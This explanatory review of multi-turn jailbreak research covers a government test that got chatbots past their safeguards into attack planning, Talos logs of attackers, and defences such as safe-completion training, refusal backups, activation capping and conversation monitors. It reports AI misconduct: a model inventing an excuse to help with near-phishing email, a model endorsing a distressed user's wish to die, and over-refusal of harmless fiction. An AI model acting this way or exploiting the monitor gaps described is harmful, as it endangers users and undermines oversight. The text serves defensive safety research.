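The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released its findings on 18 November in the report *Artificial Intelligence*. Each product produced feasible information for planning an attack in less than 12 hours. Safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is far more than most automated judges can do.

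GAO ran only one test on each product. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Four successes in four attempts prove that the safeguards can fail, but they don't establish a success rate of 100%. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen.

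The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have supplied the same material, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test. GAO agrees that the information wasn't new, but says the danger lies in how fast the products turned it into a plan, within hours instead of weeks or months. A control group would have shown how much time the products saved.

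GAO withheld its techniques to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't know whether it used fiction. But some of its messages evidently looked harmful enough to trigger the safeguards, so it probably did not use model-invented scenarios, in which no user message states a harmful goal.

Tests show what a determined investigator can achieve, but criminals may not go to the same trouble. *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Talos, Cisco's security research group, analyses logs that real attackers left behind when they used AI tools, mostly for programming. Most of them simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos doesn't list fiction among their methods, though some attackers tried to shape the model's persona in advance. Attackers careful enough not to leave logs behind may behave differently, and logs from coding tools are unlikely to contain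 stories.

In one of the cases, a model supplied the basic working parts of an attacker's project and only then objected, more and more strongly. A judge that read only the last reply might record a refusal, even though the attacker already had much of what they wanted.

In another case, an operator wanted to send bulk email to a large collection of addresses, and the model at first called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of the service. The model reversed its judgement and invented an explanation, which the operator had never suggested, for why the data seemed to come from other companies. This resembles a model-invented scenario in that the model supplied a false premise and then relied on it. But the operator had proposed the plan and openly stated its purpose, and the model invented only an excuse for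 it.

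## Whether the gradual build-up matters or only the number of attempts

Models often comply over several turns with requests that they refuse in a single message. One explanation, the build-up view, is that the earlier conversation changes how the model behaves, so that it accepts in the eighth turn what it would have refused in the first. Another, the repeated-tries view, is that the model behaves much the same throughout, and a longer conversation gives it more chances to comply. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar question about comparisons between attack methods, because one method may have a higher success rate only because it had a larger search budget.

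If only the number of attempts matters, developers can measure most of the risk by sending single prompts many times, which takes far fewer resources than holding long conversations. Researchers have measured internal drift in models during multi-turn attacks, which is consistent with the view that gradual build-up matters, but it doesn't show how much of the success rate the drift explains.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

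Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries don't affect one another. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries has the same form as the bound for small risks that add up over many turns:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a probability of $p = 0.1$ of complying on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, the probability that it complies at least once in $k = 10$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Repeated attempts can therefore succeed even if the model is no more likely to comply on the tenth than on the first.

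The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Attempts in fresh conversations come close to this, but retries within one conversation don't, because the model's input then includes its earlier refusals.

The simple formula also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If half the goals are achieved on 20% of tries and the other half never are, the average for a single try is still 10%, but ten tries achieve only about 45% of the goals, and no number of tries can achieve more than half. For a given average, the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the real figure is lower when some goals are harder than others.

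Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of goals with at least one success is then approximately

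$$\text{ASR}@N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The number $\alpha$ determines how quickly extra tries pay off. If it is 0.4, ten times as many tries leave about 40% as many goals unachieved. If it is close to zero, many goals are nearly impossible and persistence gains little.

From 100 tries per goal, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. In their model of an attack, a try is one prompt and one reply, so repeated tries can produce high success rates without a multi-turn conversation.

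Repetition also helps when each try is a whole conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns, with all the user's messages written in advance. On a small DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% of them succeeded on one run, 66.5% within five runs and 77.9% within ten. If all the conversations had been equally likely to succeed, about 79% would have succeeded within five runs and 95% within ten, so some were evidently much harder than others. Running the same messages up to ten times still nearly tripled the success rate, though part of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, since each extra run is another chance for one.

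### Gradual build-up against plain persistence

In *SoK*, Li and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving four models 100 harmful requests in three ways. They asked directly, asked directly and reworded the request up to ten times after refusals, or used an existing method called Foot-in-the-Door to build up to the request within ten turns through related, initially harmless topics.

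The table shows success rates in percent. The last column applies the simple formula to the direct rate and gives the highest success rate that could be expected from ten fresh conversations with the same direct requests.

| Model | Direct request | Reworded retries | Gradual build-up | Ceiling for ten fresh tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 | over 99 |
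| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 | 40 |

Retries added between two and six percentage points, while the build-up added at least 39. This doesn't rule out the view that only the number of attempts matters, because the retries all took place in the same conversation. Li and colleagues found in their role-play study, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, that a refusal in the history makes compliance less likely. Someone who keeps asking in the same conversation is therefore less likely to succeed than someone who starts a new one.

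The experiment didn't include fresh conversations, which would have been the fairer test. The build-up exceeded the ceiling for ten fresh tries only on Llama-3.3-70B, and by so little that chance could explain it. Ten fresh tries would probably score well below the ceiling, since a model may refuse some requests every time, but without knowing how far below, we can't tell whether the build-up does better. The table does show that a build-up works much better than nagging.

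In the role-play study, sending each message without the conversation history lowered the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 94% to roughly 70%, so most of the success didn't depend on the history. The separate messages still contained an assigned role and softened wording, so they were much more effective than plain requests would have been.

Another reason for caution about the table is that *SoK* used only one judge, GPT-4o, for all three conditions. In MT-JailBench, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell sharply when three judges had to agree. If the judge in *SoK* was too lenient toward the kind of reply that ends a gradual build-up, some of the apparent advantage is measurement error.

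A second experiment in *SoK* controls better for the number of attempts. It asked seven open models 50 harmful questions after a series of preparatory questions that became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or varied in random order. The number of turns was the same in each case, so extra turns can't explain any difference.

The average success rate across the seven models was 89% with the steady increase, 77% with mild questions and 60% with the random order. On Llama-3, the steady increase reached 82%, compared with 46% and 48% for the other two methods, a difference too large to be chance. But the steady increase wasn't necessary on three of the models, since mild questions worked just as well on the two Vicuna models and the random order did on Mistral.

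This is the best evidence in *SoK* that the content of a conversation matters as well as its length. Li and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with the way an attack is organised making some difference. The seven models are small and fairly old, and the tester eventually asked for something harmful in every conversation, so the results are only indirect evidence about scenarios that a model invents.

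### Comparing single messages with conversations

Another approach is to pursue the same harmful aim once in a single message and once in a conversation. Song and colleagues found with *MultiBreak* that conversations succeeded more often, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single messages did worst, the success rate was up to 44.8 percentage points higher with six turns.

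The two sets of prompts had the same aims but came from different sources. An existing attack program called ADV-LLM wrote the single messages. The conversations came from models that Song and colleagues had repeatedly trained on the models' own successful attacks. The researchers also kept a conversation only if it had worked in at least 75% of its trials across several test models and judges, which gives the conversations a large advantage. The difference could reflect better writing and stricter selection as much as the number of turns. The 44.8-point figure also comes from categories picked for their low single-message results, and some of those results were probably low by chance.

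A smaller test in the paper's appendix used 50 new harmful requests and apparently didn't select for success. Its gains were much weaker:

| Model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the longer conversations succeeded less often than the shorter ones, which doesn't fit the idea that more turns simply mean more success. With only 50 requests, a rate of 8% is four successes, so the smaller differences mean little. The single messages and the conversations also differed in more than length, because the single messages were the original requests, while a model trained to attack wrote the conversations.

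A fair comparison would keep the wording the same and change only how it is divided into messages. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on whether they are sent in one message or several. It also concludes that a model protected against either form may still be vulnerable to the other, so splitting a prompt into turns doesn't always help the attacker.

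The conversations in *MultiBreak* also couldn't build on a setting that the model had made up, because their user messages were written in advance.

### How much of a conversation an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of the conversation successful attacks needed. They removed the user's earliest messages and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. If the judge's score was about as high as before, the attack did not need the removed messages.

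They call the number of messages that are still needed the effective horizon. Let $v_j$ be the judge's original score at turn $j$, and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ the score when only the last $k$ messages up to that turn are sent again. With a small permitted drop $\epsilon$, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,k \in \{1, \dots, j\} : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\,\}.$$

Suppose an attack took five messages. If replaying only the last one or the last two fails, but replaying the last three succeeds, the effective horizon is 3. Dividing by the original length gives a ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every message. If replaying all five fails, the horizon is undefined.

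In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the average ratio was 0.51, so about half the messages were enough. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 with one method and 0.68 with another. The ratio of a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so these averages imply that the last message would have worked as a single-turn attack in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the build-up view, in which every step prepares the model for the next. The build-up may still matter, because five-turn attacks needed two or three messages on average.

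Repeated tries can also distort the measurement. A five-turn attack has four possible shortened versions, and each is another chance to succeed. If every replay had a 30% chance of reaching the old score, however many messages it contained, at least one of the four would succeed 76% of the time. The attack would then seem to need only its later messages, even though length made no difference. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the replays could give more robust estimates, and that the horizon depends on the judge and the permitted drop.

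They also stress that a message can be unnecessary in the replay but still have been necessary for finding the attack. An attacker who reads the model's third reply may learn what to ask in the fourth message, and anyone can then send that message without the first three. In such a case, the conversation changed what the attacker knew, not how the model behaved. Neither of the two views quite covers this, because the attempts aren't independent (each one improves the next), yet the model needn't have become more compliant.

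### Deleting the turn that invented the setting

Model-invented scenarios should be harder to shorten. If the setting first appears in the reply at turn $k$, and later messages refer to it, a replay has to go back at least that far:

$$H_{\text{eff}} \ge j - k + 1.$$

In the story of the two bakers, Odile swaps the sugar in the first reply and the diary page comes in the third. By the inequality, the horizon is 3, which is the whole conversation. If the user sent only the request for a page of Odile's diary, the model wouldn't know who Odile was and would probably write about someone with nothing to hide.

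Even sending all three messages again might not bring back the sabotage, because the model writes new replies and Odile might win the fair honestly the second time. A better test would keep the original conversation and change only the reply that introduced the malicious element. If the gradual build-up matters, this edit should have more effect than a change to any other reply. If only the number of attempts matters, it should have little effect, since the user has just as many turns left.

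No test of this on model-invented scenarios has turned up so far. The closest study, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), covers ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics. Li, Li and colleagues took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit and replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged". They then sent the user's later messages again and let the model write new replies.

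They tried this on 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one such replacement improved the final result. On average, replacing a reply helped at 31.5% of the positions tested, hurt at 10.8% and changed nothing at the other 57.7%. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation barely predicted its influence.

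Some of these improvements could have come from rerunning a failed conversation. To check, the researchers replayed 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the edits. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the unedited replay, 35 a worse one and 127 the same. The average gain was small, about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but larger than chance would explain. Particular replies therefore influenced what came later, beyond the effect of trying again.

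Most of the jailbreak studies lack an unedited replay of the conversation. Without one, a researcher who deletes a turn and sees the harmful passage disappear can't tell whether the deletion removed it or it would have disappeared anyway. This matters even with settings meant to make a model's output repeatable. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their most influential edits three times under such settings, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

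For stories, blanking out a whole reply would be too crude. "What happens next?" makes no sense after the word "Acknowledged", so the harmful passage would disappear along with the plot. It would be better to rewrite the first reply so that Odile and Bram are still rivals but nobody touches the sugar. The two views then make different predictions:

| Test | Build-up view | Repeated-tries view |
|---|---|---|
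| Replay with no edit | Harm returns about as often as before | Harm returns about as often as before |
| Make the inventing reply harmless | Harm becomes much rarer | Little change |
| Edit an unrelated reply by the same amount | Little change | Little change |
| Use the same number of turns in short, fresh conversations | Less harm than in one long conversation | About as much harm |

The model might also invent something new after the salt is edited out, such as Odile bribing a judge in the second reply or stealing a recipe in the third. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of adding a malicious element, about 65% of ten-turn stories would contain at least one. Repeated attempts would then explain how the scenario starts, but the model would stay with it because of the conversation history.

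Researchers could separate these two effects by recording how often a new malicious element appears after the edit and whether later replies build on it. If Odile nearly always finds another way to cheat, deleting the salt will hardly lower the rate of harm, even though every later scene depends on some earlier invention.

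## Training models to stay safe through a whole conversation

The model has to handle each new chapter well, however the story has changed, because blocking one idea won't make Odile's story safe if she nearly always finds another way to cheat. Several recent defences try to achieve this by changing the model itself, either in training or while it runs. Their tests give only indirect evidence about scenarios that a model invents.

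### Rewarding a safe and useful reply

When a user only asks what happens next, any harm is in the reply. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025, suits this case because its reward, helpfulness times safety ($h \cdot s$), depends on the reply. Suppose the user asks how Bram got into the locked flour store. With some made-up scores, the possible replies compare like this:

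| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tense scene with working instructions for the lock | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The same scene with the method left vague | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training would strongly favour the vague scene, and refusing would earn no more than giving the instructions.

Before this stage, the model learns from worked examples in which it answers in full, gives only general guidance, or declines and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour from judging whether a request sought advice on wrongdoing to judging whether the reply would make harm materially easier. The new criterion is close to the story-removal test.

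OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by nine percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and by ten on openly malicious ones. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training is better evidence. On 2,000 prompts, people rated 90% of replies safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time.

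GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Critics objected in 2026 that such models can still leak harmful detail in replies that don't directly answer the question. The score also applies to one reply at a time, so it could miss a method spread over several chapters of a story.

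### Training on whole dialogues

Developers can also train a model on complete conversations. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small open models. It builds on an earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply opens by complying, the model continues much as it would have without safety training.

One method trains the model to begin each response with a short assessment of what the user wants and whether the request could cause real harm. The model then writes down its decision to comply or refuse before answering the user, so the decision influences the whole answer.

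The training conversations grow from starting prompts that the researchers already know to be harmful or harmless, in equal numbers. This makes a very simple reward possible:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = d^* \text{ and the reply is not empty,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the model's decision in the last turn. The correct decision $d^*$ is "refuse" if the starting prompt was harmful and "comply" if it was harmless. The condition about empty replies stops the model from announcing a refusal and then writing nothing. A second version of the method uses a classifier to score the reply itself. It also gives the model a third option, which is to redirect the user to something safe.

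Ma and colleagues trained models on five types of multi-turn attack, then tested them on three collections of conversations not used in training. In the table, the first three columns give the percentage of safe replies. The last two give the percentage of prompts the model refused in two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | MultiBreak | CoSafe | MHJ | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
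|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.8 | 84.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama, simple reward | 96.6 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama, classifier reward | 99.2 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 23.8 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen, simple reward | 97.6 | 99.3 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, classifier reward | 92.8 | 98.4 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The training nearly eliminated unsafe replies on MultiBreak and CoSafe. On MHJ, the set of jailbreaks written by human testers, 25% to 42% of replies were still unsafe. The rate may be even higher on unfamiliar attacks, since two of the five attack types used in training came from the same human study as MHJ.

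Safety depended on the training method as well as the training conversations. When the researchers trained the models on the same data with ordinary worked examples, average safety across five test sets was 75.9% for Llama and 59.9% for Qwen. With the simple reward, it was 90.4% for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen.

However, the training sharply increased over-refusal. With the simple reward, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, even though half of their training conversations had been harmless.

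Labels based on the starting prompt can be wrong when the model invents the harmful scenario itself. A conversation that starts with a story about two bakers would be labeled harmless, so the rule would reward the model for complying in the last turn even if the story by then included a working method for opening locks. The classifier version checks the reply, but it also rewards compliance in conversations labeled harmless. To train on such stories, developers would have to label each one by how it ends. The written assessment might help even without new labels, because it covers possible harm as well as the user's intent.

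*TRACE*, by Li and colleagues, suggests that training may not require whole conversations. Its method, which trains on single requests, had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack, and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 1.23 points.

They also prove a bound that shows when this kind of training can carry over to conversations:

$$\text{risk} \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L.$$

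$B$ is the risk the original model would run in the conversations that the new model has. $\rho$ is the share of that risk for which the training data contain a request with the same harmful intent, and $\Delta$ is how strongly training suppressed harmful text after those requests. $\varepsilon$ allows for differences between a single request and a long conversation, and $L$ is any risk that training adds elsewhere.

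With $\Delta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $L = 0$, the bound is 38% of $B$ if the training requests cover 80% of the risk. If they cover only 10%, it is 92%, which is almost no guarantee. A story requested by a user with no harmful intent is probably closer to the second case. *ShallowDefend* has a similar gap because it also learns to refuse only from material already identified as harmful.

### Several independent ways to refuse

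A model's refusal signal can also be too easy to switch off. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, confirmed on four models that deleting one direction is enough to do this. They call such models fail-open, meaning that the model complies when one part of its safety mechanism fails, whereas a fail-closed model would still refuse.

To build one, they train in rounds. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal, block it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful prompts without them. Blocking means subtracting the part of the activations $h$ that lies along those directions:

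$$h' = h - Q Q^{\top} h.$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the blocked directions. If $h = (3, 4, 2)$ and the first blocked direction is the first axis, the model has to base its refusal on $(0, 4, 2)$. If the second round blocks the second axis too, only $(0, 0, 2)$ is left. On harmless prompts, the researchers block nothing and train the model to answer as the original model did.

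After up to ten rounds of training on each of five models, six kinds of single-message attack succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time, compared with about 28% on the original models (calculated from the published results). The rate for the best competing defence was 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Coalson and Hong also tested whether the new mechanisms were independent. Removing all ten directions from their version of Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful replies only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round had blocked only the newest direction, the share rose to 97%. This is good evidence that the method produces working backups and not just more directions.

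The backups also helped against repeated attempts. An attack that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each prompt succeeded on 98% of prompts with the original Llama-2-7B and 14% with the retrained model. For Gemma-2-2B, retraining lowered the rate from 82% to 12%.

The method needs about twice as much computation per training step as ordinary fine-tuning. It also causes some over-refusal. Across the five models, the average share of harmless XSTest requests that they answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The change ranged from a fall of 26 points on Llama-2-7B to a rise of two points on Qwen2.5-14B. The training data included other prompts from XSTest, so over-refusal could be worse on kinds of request that weren't in the training data.

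None of the six attacks ran over several turns. In the test closest to a story, the researchers wrote the first words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. A model that has written five chapters is in a somewhat similar position, since its own text already leads towards a sixth. The average attack success rate in this test fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it stayed above 83% on Llama-3-8B, even though that model had resisted the six ordinary attacks best, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%.

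Extra refusal mechanisms also don't help if the text triggers none of them. A chapter of Odile's story may fail to trigger even ten mechanisms if the model represents it internally as benign, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with the replies they examined.

### Keeping the model close to the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* presents a defence that leaves training alone and corrects the model while it runs. The axis is a representation direction $v$, of length 1, that separates the default assistant character from other characters. Activation capping sets a floor $\tau$ for how far the activations must extend towards the assistant:

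$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If the floor is 2 and the projection $h \cdot v$ is 0.5, the formula adds $1.5v$ to bring the projection up to 2. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. The researchers apply the formula at several neighbouring layers.

Researchers tested activation capping, which keeps certain internal activations from falling below a floor in chosen layers, on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1,100 prompts that gave the model a role likely to comply, then asked a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

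They also replayed the user messages from a few long conversations, this time with capping. In one, a simulated user was in distress, and Llama had originally drifted from its usual character and ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the messages as signs of serious distress. This is only one case, but the user wasn't attempting a jailbreak, so it is more relevant to innocent stories than most attack tests are.

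Capping could make fiction worse, because a good villain shouldn't sound like a helpful assistant. Poets, bards and ghosts are among the characters far from the assistant in these models, and Odile's diary presumably needs a voice some distance from it too. The floor is also roughly the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably changes many replies that haven't drifted.

One replayed conversation suggests that a model can still role-play after this training. Qwen agreed to play a broker who deals in inside information, but it refused the user's harmful questions or answered with ethical alternatives. That is good behaviour if the user wants to trade on inside information, but it would make a crooked broker in a novel unconvincing. None of the four ability tests measured story quality, and the researchers say that using such methods in real products remains an open challenge.

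### What writers may lose

Even training intended to make models more helpful can make them worse at discussing fiction. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from refusing sensitive questions that have a safe and useful answer. They had each model reword such questions to bring out a legitimate purpose, use the rewording to improve its original answers, and then train on the improved answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge found the trained model's answers more helpful than the original's in 89.7% of cases and less helpful in 9.1%.

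One of the examples published by Manoranjan and colleagues went wrong. A user asked about the best way to get away with murder in the plot of a mystery novel. The original model listed plot devices such as red herrings and an unreliable narrator. The trained model wrote about emotional resonance and responsible storytelling and gave some general suggestions, but never produced a proper list. The rewording step had correctly turned the question into one about plot devices, but the trained model answers the original wording. They think it treated the word "murder" as a warning sign.

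One example isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and another had the opposite result. When a user asked how to "blow up" their creative writing process, the original Qwen3.5-27B took the phrase literally and declined to help destroy it. The trained version gave useful advice about breaking old habits.

When seven models used the rewording method without further training, it helped most on openly harmful prompts, many of which the models would otherwise have refused. On harmless prompts, the judge preferred the new answers 31.9% of the time and the original ones 32.0%. Most questions from novelists are presumably harmless, so on average the method gives novelists little to make up for its occasional vagueness.

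Tests of over-refusal can easily miss this problem. Coalson and Hong counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so the vague advice to the mystery novelist would have counted as compliant. A developer using such a test could report very few refusals even if the model was giving writers increasingly dull villains.

Fiction has only a small part in the evidence for any of these defences:

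| Defence | Attacks or prompts in the tests | Evidence on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completions | Single prompts | Results by type of harm and intent, with no separate figures for stories |
| Training on whole dialogues | Multi-turn attacks | No separate figures, though fictional framing is one of the tactics in MHJ |
| Fail-closed alignment | Single-message attacks | One published example of a refusal despite a fictional frame that the attacker supplied |
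| Activation capping | Assigned roles and a few long conversations | Role-play, and measurements of drift in writing conversations, but not the quality of the writing |
| *SHARD* | Single prompts | One published example, the mystery novel |

Researchers could measure both sides of the trade-off by giving the same long stories to a model with and without the defence. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading would compare the villains, while people who knew the subject would look for anything usable outside the story. A good defence would remove the method for opening the flour store but leave Odile as spiteful as before. If the defence made her diary moralise about honesty instead, the story would be worse for the writer even though the model never refused.

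## Monitoring the conversation from outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate monitor to screen each chapter before it reaches the user. Safety training has often made models refuse harmless requests, whereas a monitor can block working instructions for opening a lock without making the villain less interesting. But many monitors check too little of the conversation to detect a scenario that the model invented.

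### What a monitor can see

Applied to the story of the two bakers, the options look like this:

| What the monitor reads | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest user message | "What happens next?" | Everything the model wrote |
| All user messages | Requests for a story, more of it and a diary page | Everything the model wrote |
| The latest reply | A forged note printed in full | A method spread over several chapters |
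| The whole conversation and the reply about to go out | The note and the spread-out method | Anything in the user's other conversations |
| Several linked conversations | All of the above | Conversations it can't connect to this user |

A system that judges the whole exchange and not one message at a time is a conversation-level monitor.

Monitors that read only user messages are the weakest against this pattern. Suppose a hundred people send the same three messages about Odile and Bram, and in two of the conversations the model happens to write working instructions for opening the flour store. A monitor that sees only the user's side has identical text in all hundred cases. For the same user messages $q_1, \dots, q_t$, therefore,

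$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmful replies}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmless replies}).$$

The monitor can stop the two harmful conversations only by also stopping the 98 harmless ones. A more capable monitor would do no better, because the user's messages don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, make a similar argument about ordinary multi-turn attacks, in which the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much detail the model gives. In those attacks, though, the user's messages serve a harmful goal and may reveal something of it.

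A monitor's effectiveness also depends on when it reads the reply. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that combines the risk of each turn, the conversation history and a check of the model's replies. The reply check runs after the user has received the reply and influences only the decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation. However, if a story's only usable passage comes in its last chapter, the warning arrives too late. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) places three checks before the model writes anything and a fourth between the finished reply and the user, which is the only one that could catch something the model has just invented.

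### Adding up weak evidence

Even a monitor that reads the whole conversation has to combine the risk scores of individual turns into one decision. Suppose it gives each of five turns a score of 0.2 and raises an alarm at 0.5. All five turns pass if it judges them one at a time, and they still pass if it averages them, because the average is also 0.2. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that no weighted average can exceed the highest single score, however long the conversation is.

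If each score is instead the probability that a turn serves a harmful purpose, and the turns are independent evidence, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance that at least one does:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The monitor now raises an alarm by the fourth turn. But an honest crime novelist whose chapters each score 0.2 also reaches 0.67. The turns of a story also aren't independent, so if five chapters mention the same bottle of poison, the formula counts one piece of evidence five times. Even a conversation that scores only 0.02 per turn passes the threshold at the 35th turn.

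Corll's own formula starts from the highest score and adds to it when suspicious turns are frequent or varied. It looks for fixed text patterns in user messages and tool outputs, so it can run without a language model. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations, some of which were role-play or creative writing. It caught nothing on two other collections, where the attackers' wording was innocuous. Corll considers such attacks out of scope for pattern matching, and a prompt like "what happens next?" would be out of scope for the same reason.

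### Blocking at the right turn

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, doesn't add up suspicion. It asks whether the next reply would complete something harmful. The chat model writes a candidate reply, and TurnGate reads it together with the conversation history and the latest message before the user sees it. It then passes or blocks the reply. The right turn to block is the first one at which the conversation would contain enough information for a capable person to achieve a harmful goal $g$:

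$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is everything TurnGate reads at turn $t$, and $\text{Suff}$ equals 1 when that information is sufficient. If it never equals 1, $t^*$ is infinite and every block is a false alarm. If Odile's recipe were dangerous and its parts came in the first, third and sixth chapters, $t^*$ would be 6. A block in the third chapter would take harmless chapters away from an honest writer, and a block in the seventh would be too late.

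To get examples with a known $t^*$, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. An evaluator marked the turn at which the attacker had enough information. They also collected conversations about 400 harmless goals with similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless ones. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the marked turns and then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the early turns and blocking exactly at $t^*$.

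The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues from goals it was not trained on. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns divide the harmful dialogues.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmless dialogues passed | Missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Everything | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per dialogue | Everything | 60.9 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
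| GPT-5.2, no special training | Everything | 82.6 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2, no special training | User messages | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama Guard | Everything | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful dialogues in time, but about half of those blocks came too early. It also blocked one in six of the harmless dialogues, which were deliberately hard cases. An attacker that could adapt to TurnGate's blocks succeeded on 26% of the goals with the smallest budget of attempts and on just under 68% with five times as many.

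These results don't prove that monitors do better because they read the replies. GPT-5.2 missed far more harmful dialogues when it read the whole conversation than when it read only the user's messages, though it also stopped fewer harmless ones. Perhaps the chat model's confident, helpful replies made the conversation look more ordinary. The chat model's replies also misled the separate program in the study of context management. A monitor needs the replies to catch a scenario that the chat model invented, but it also has to learn what to look for.

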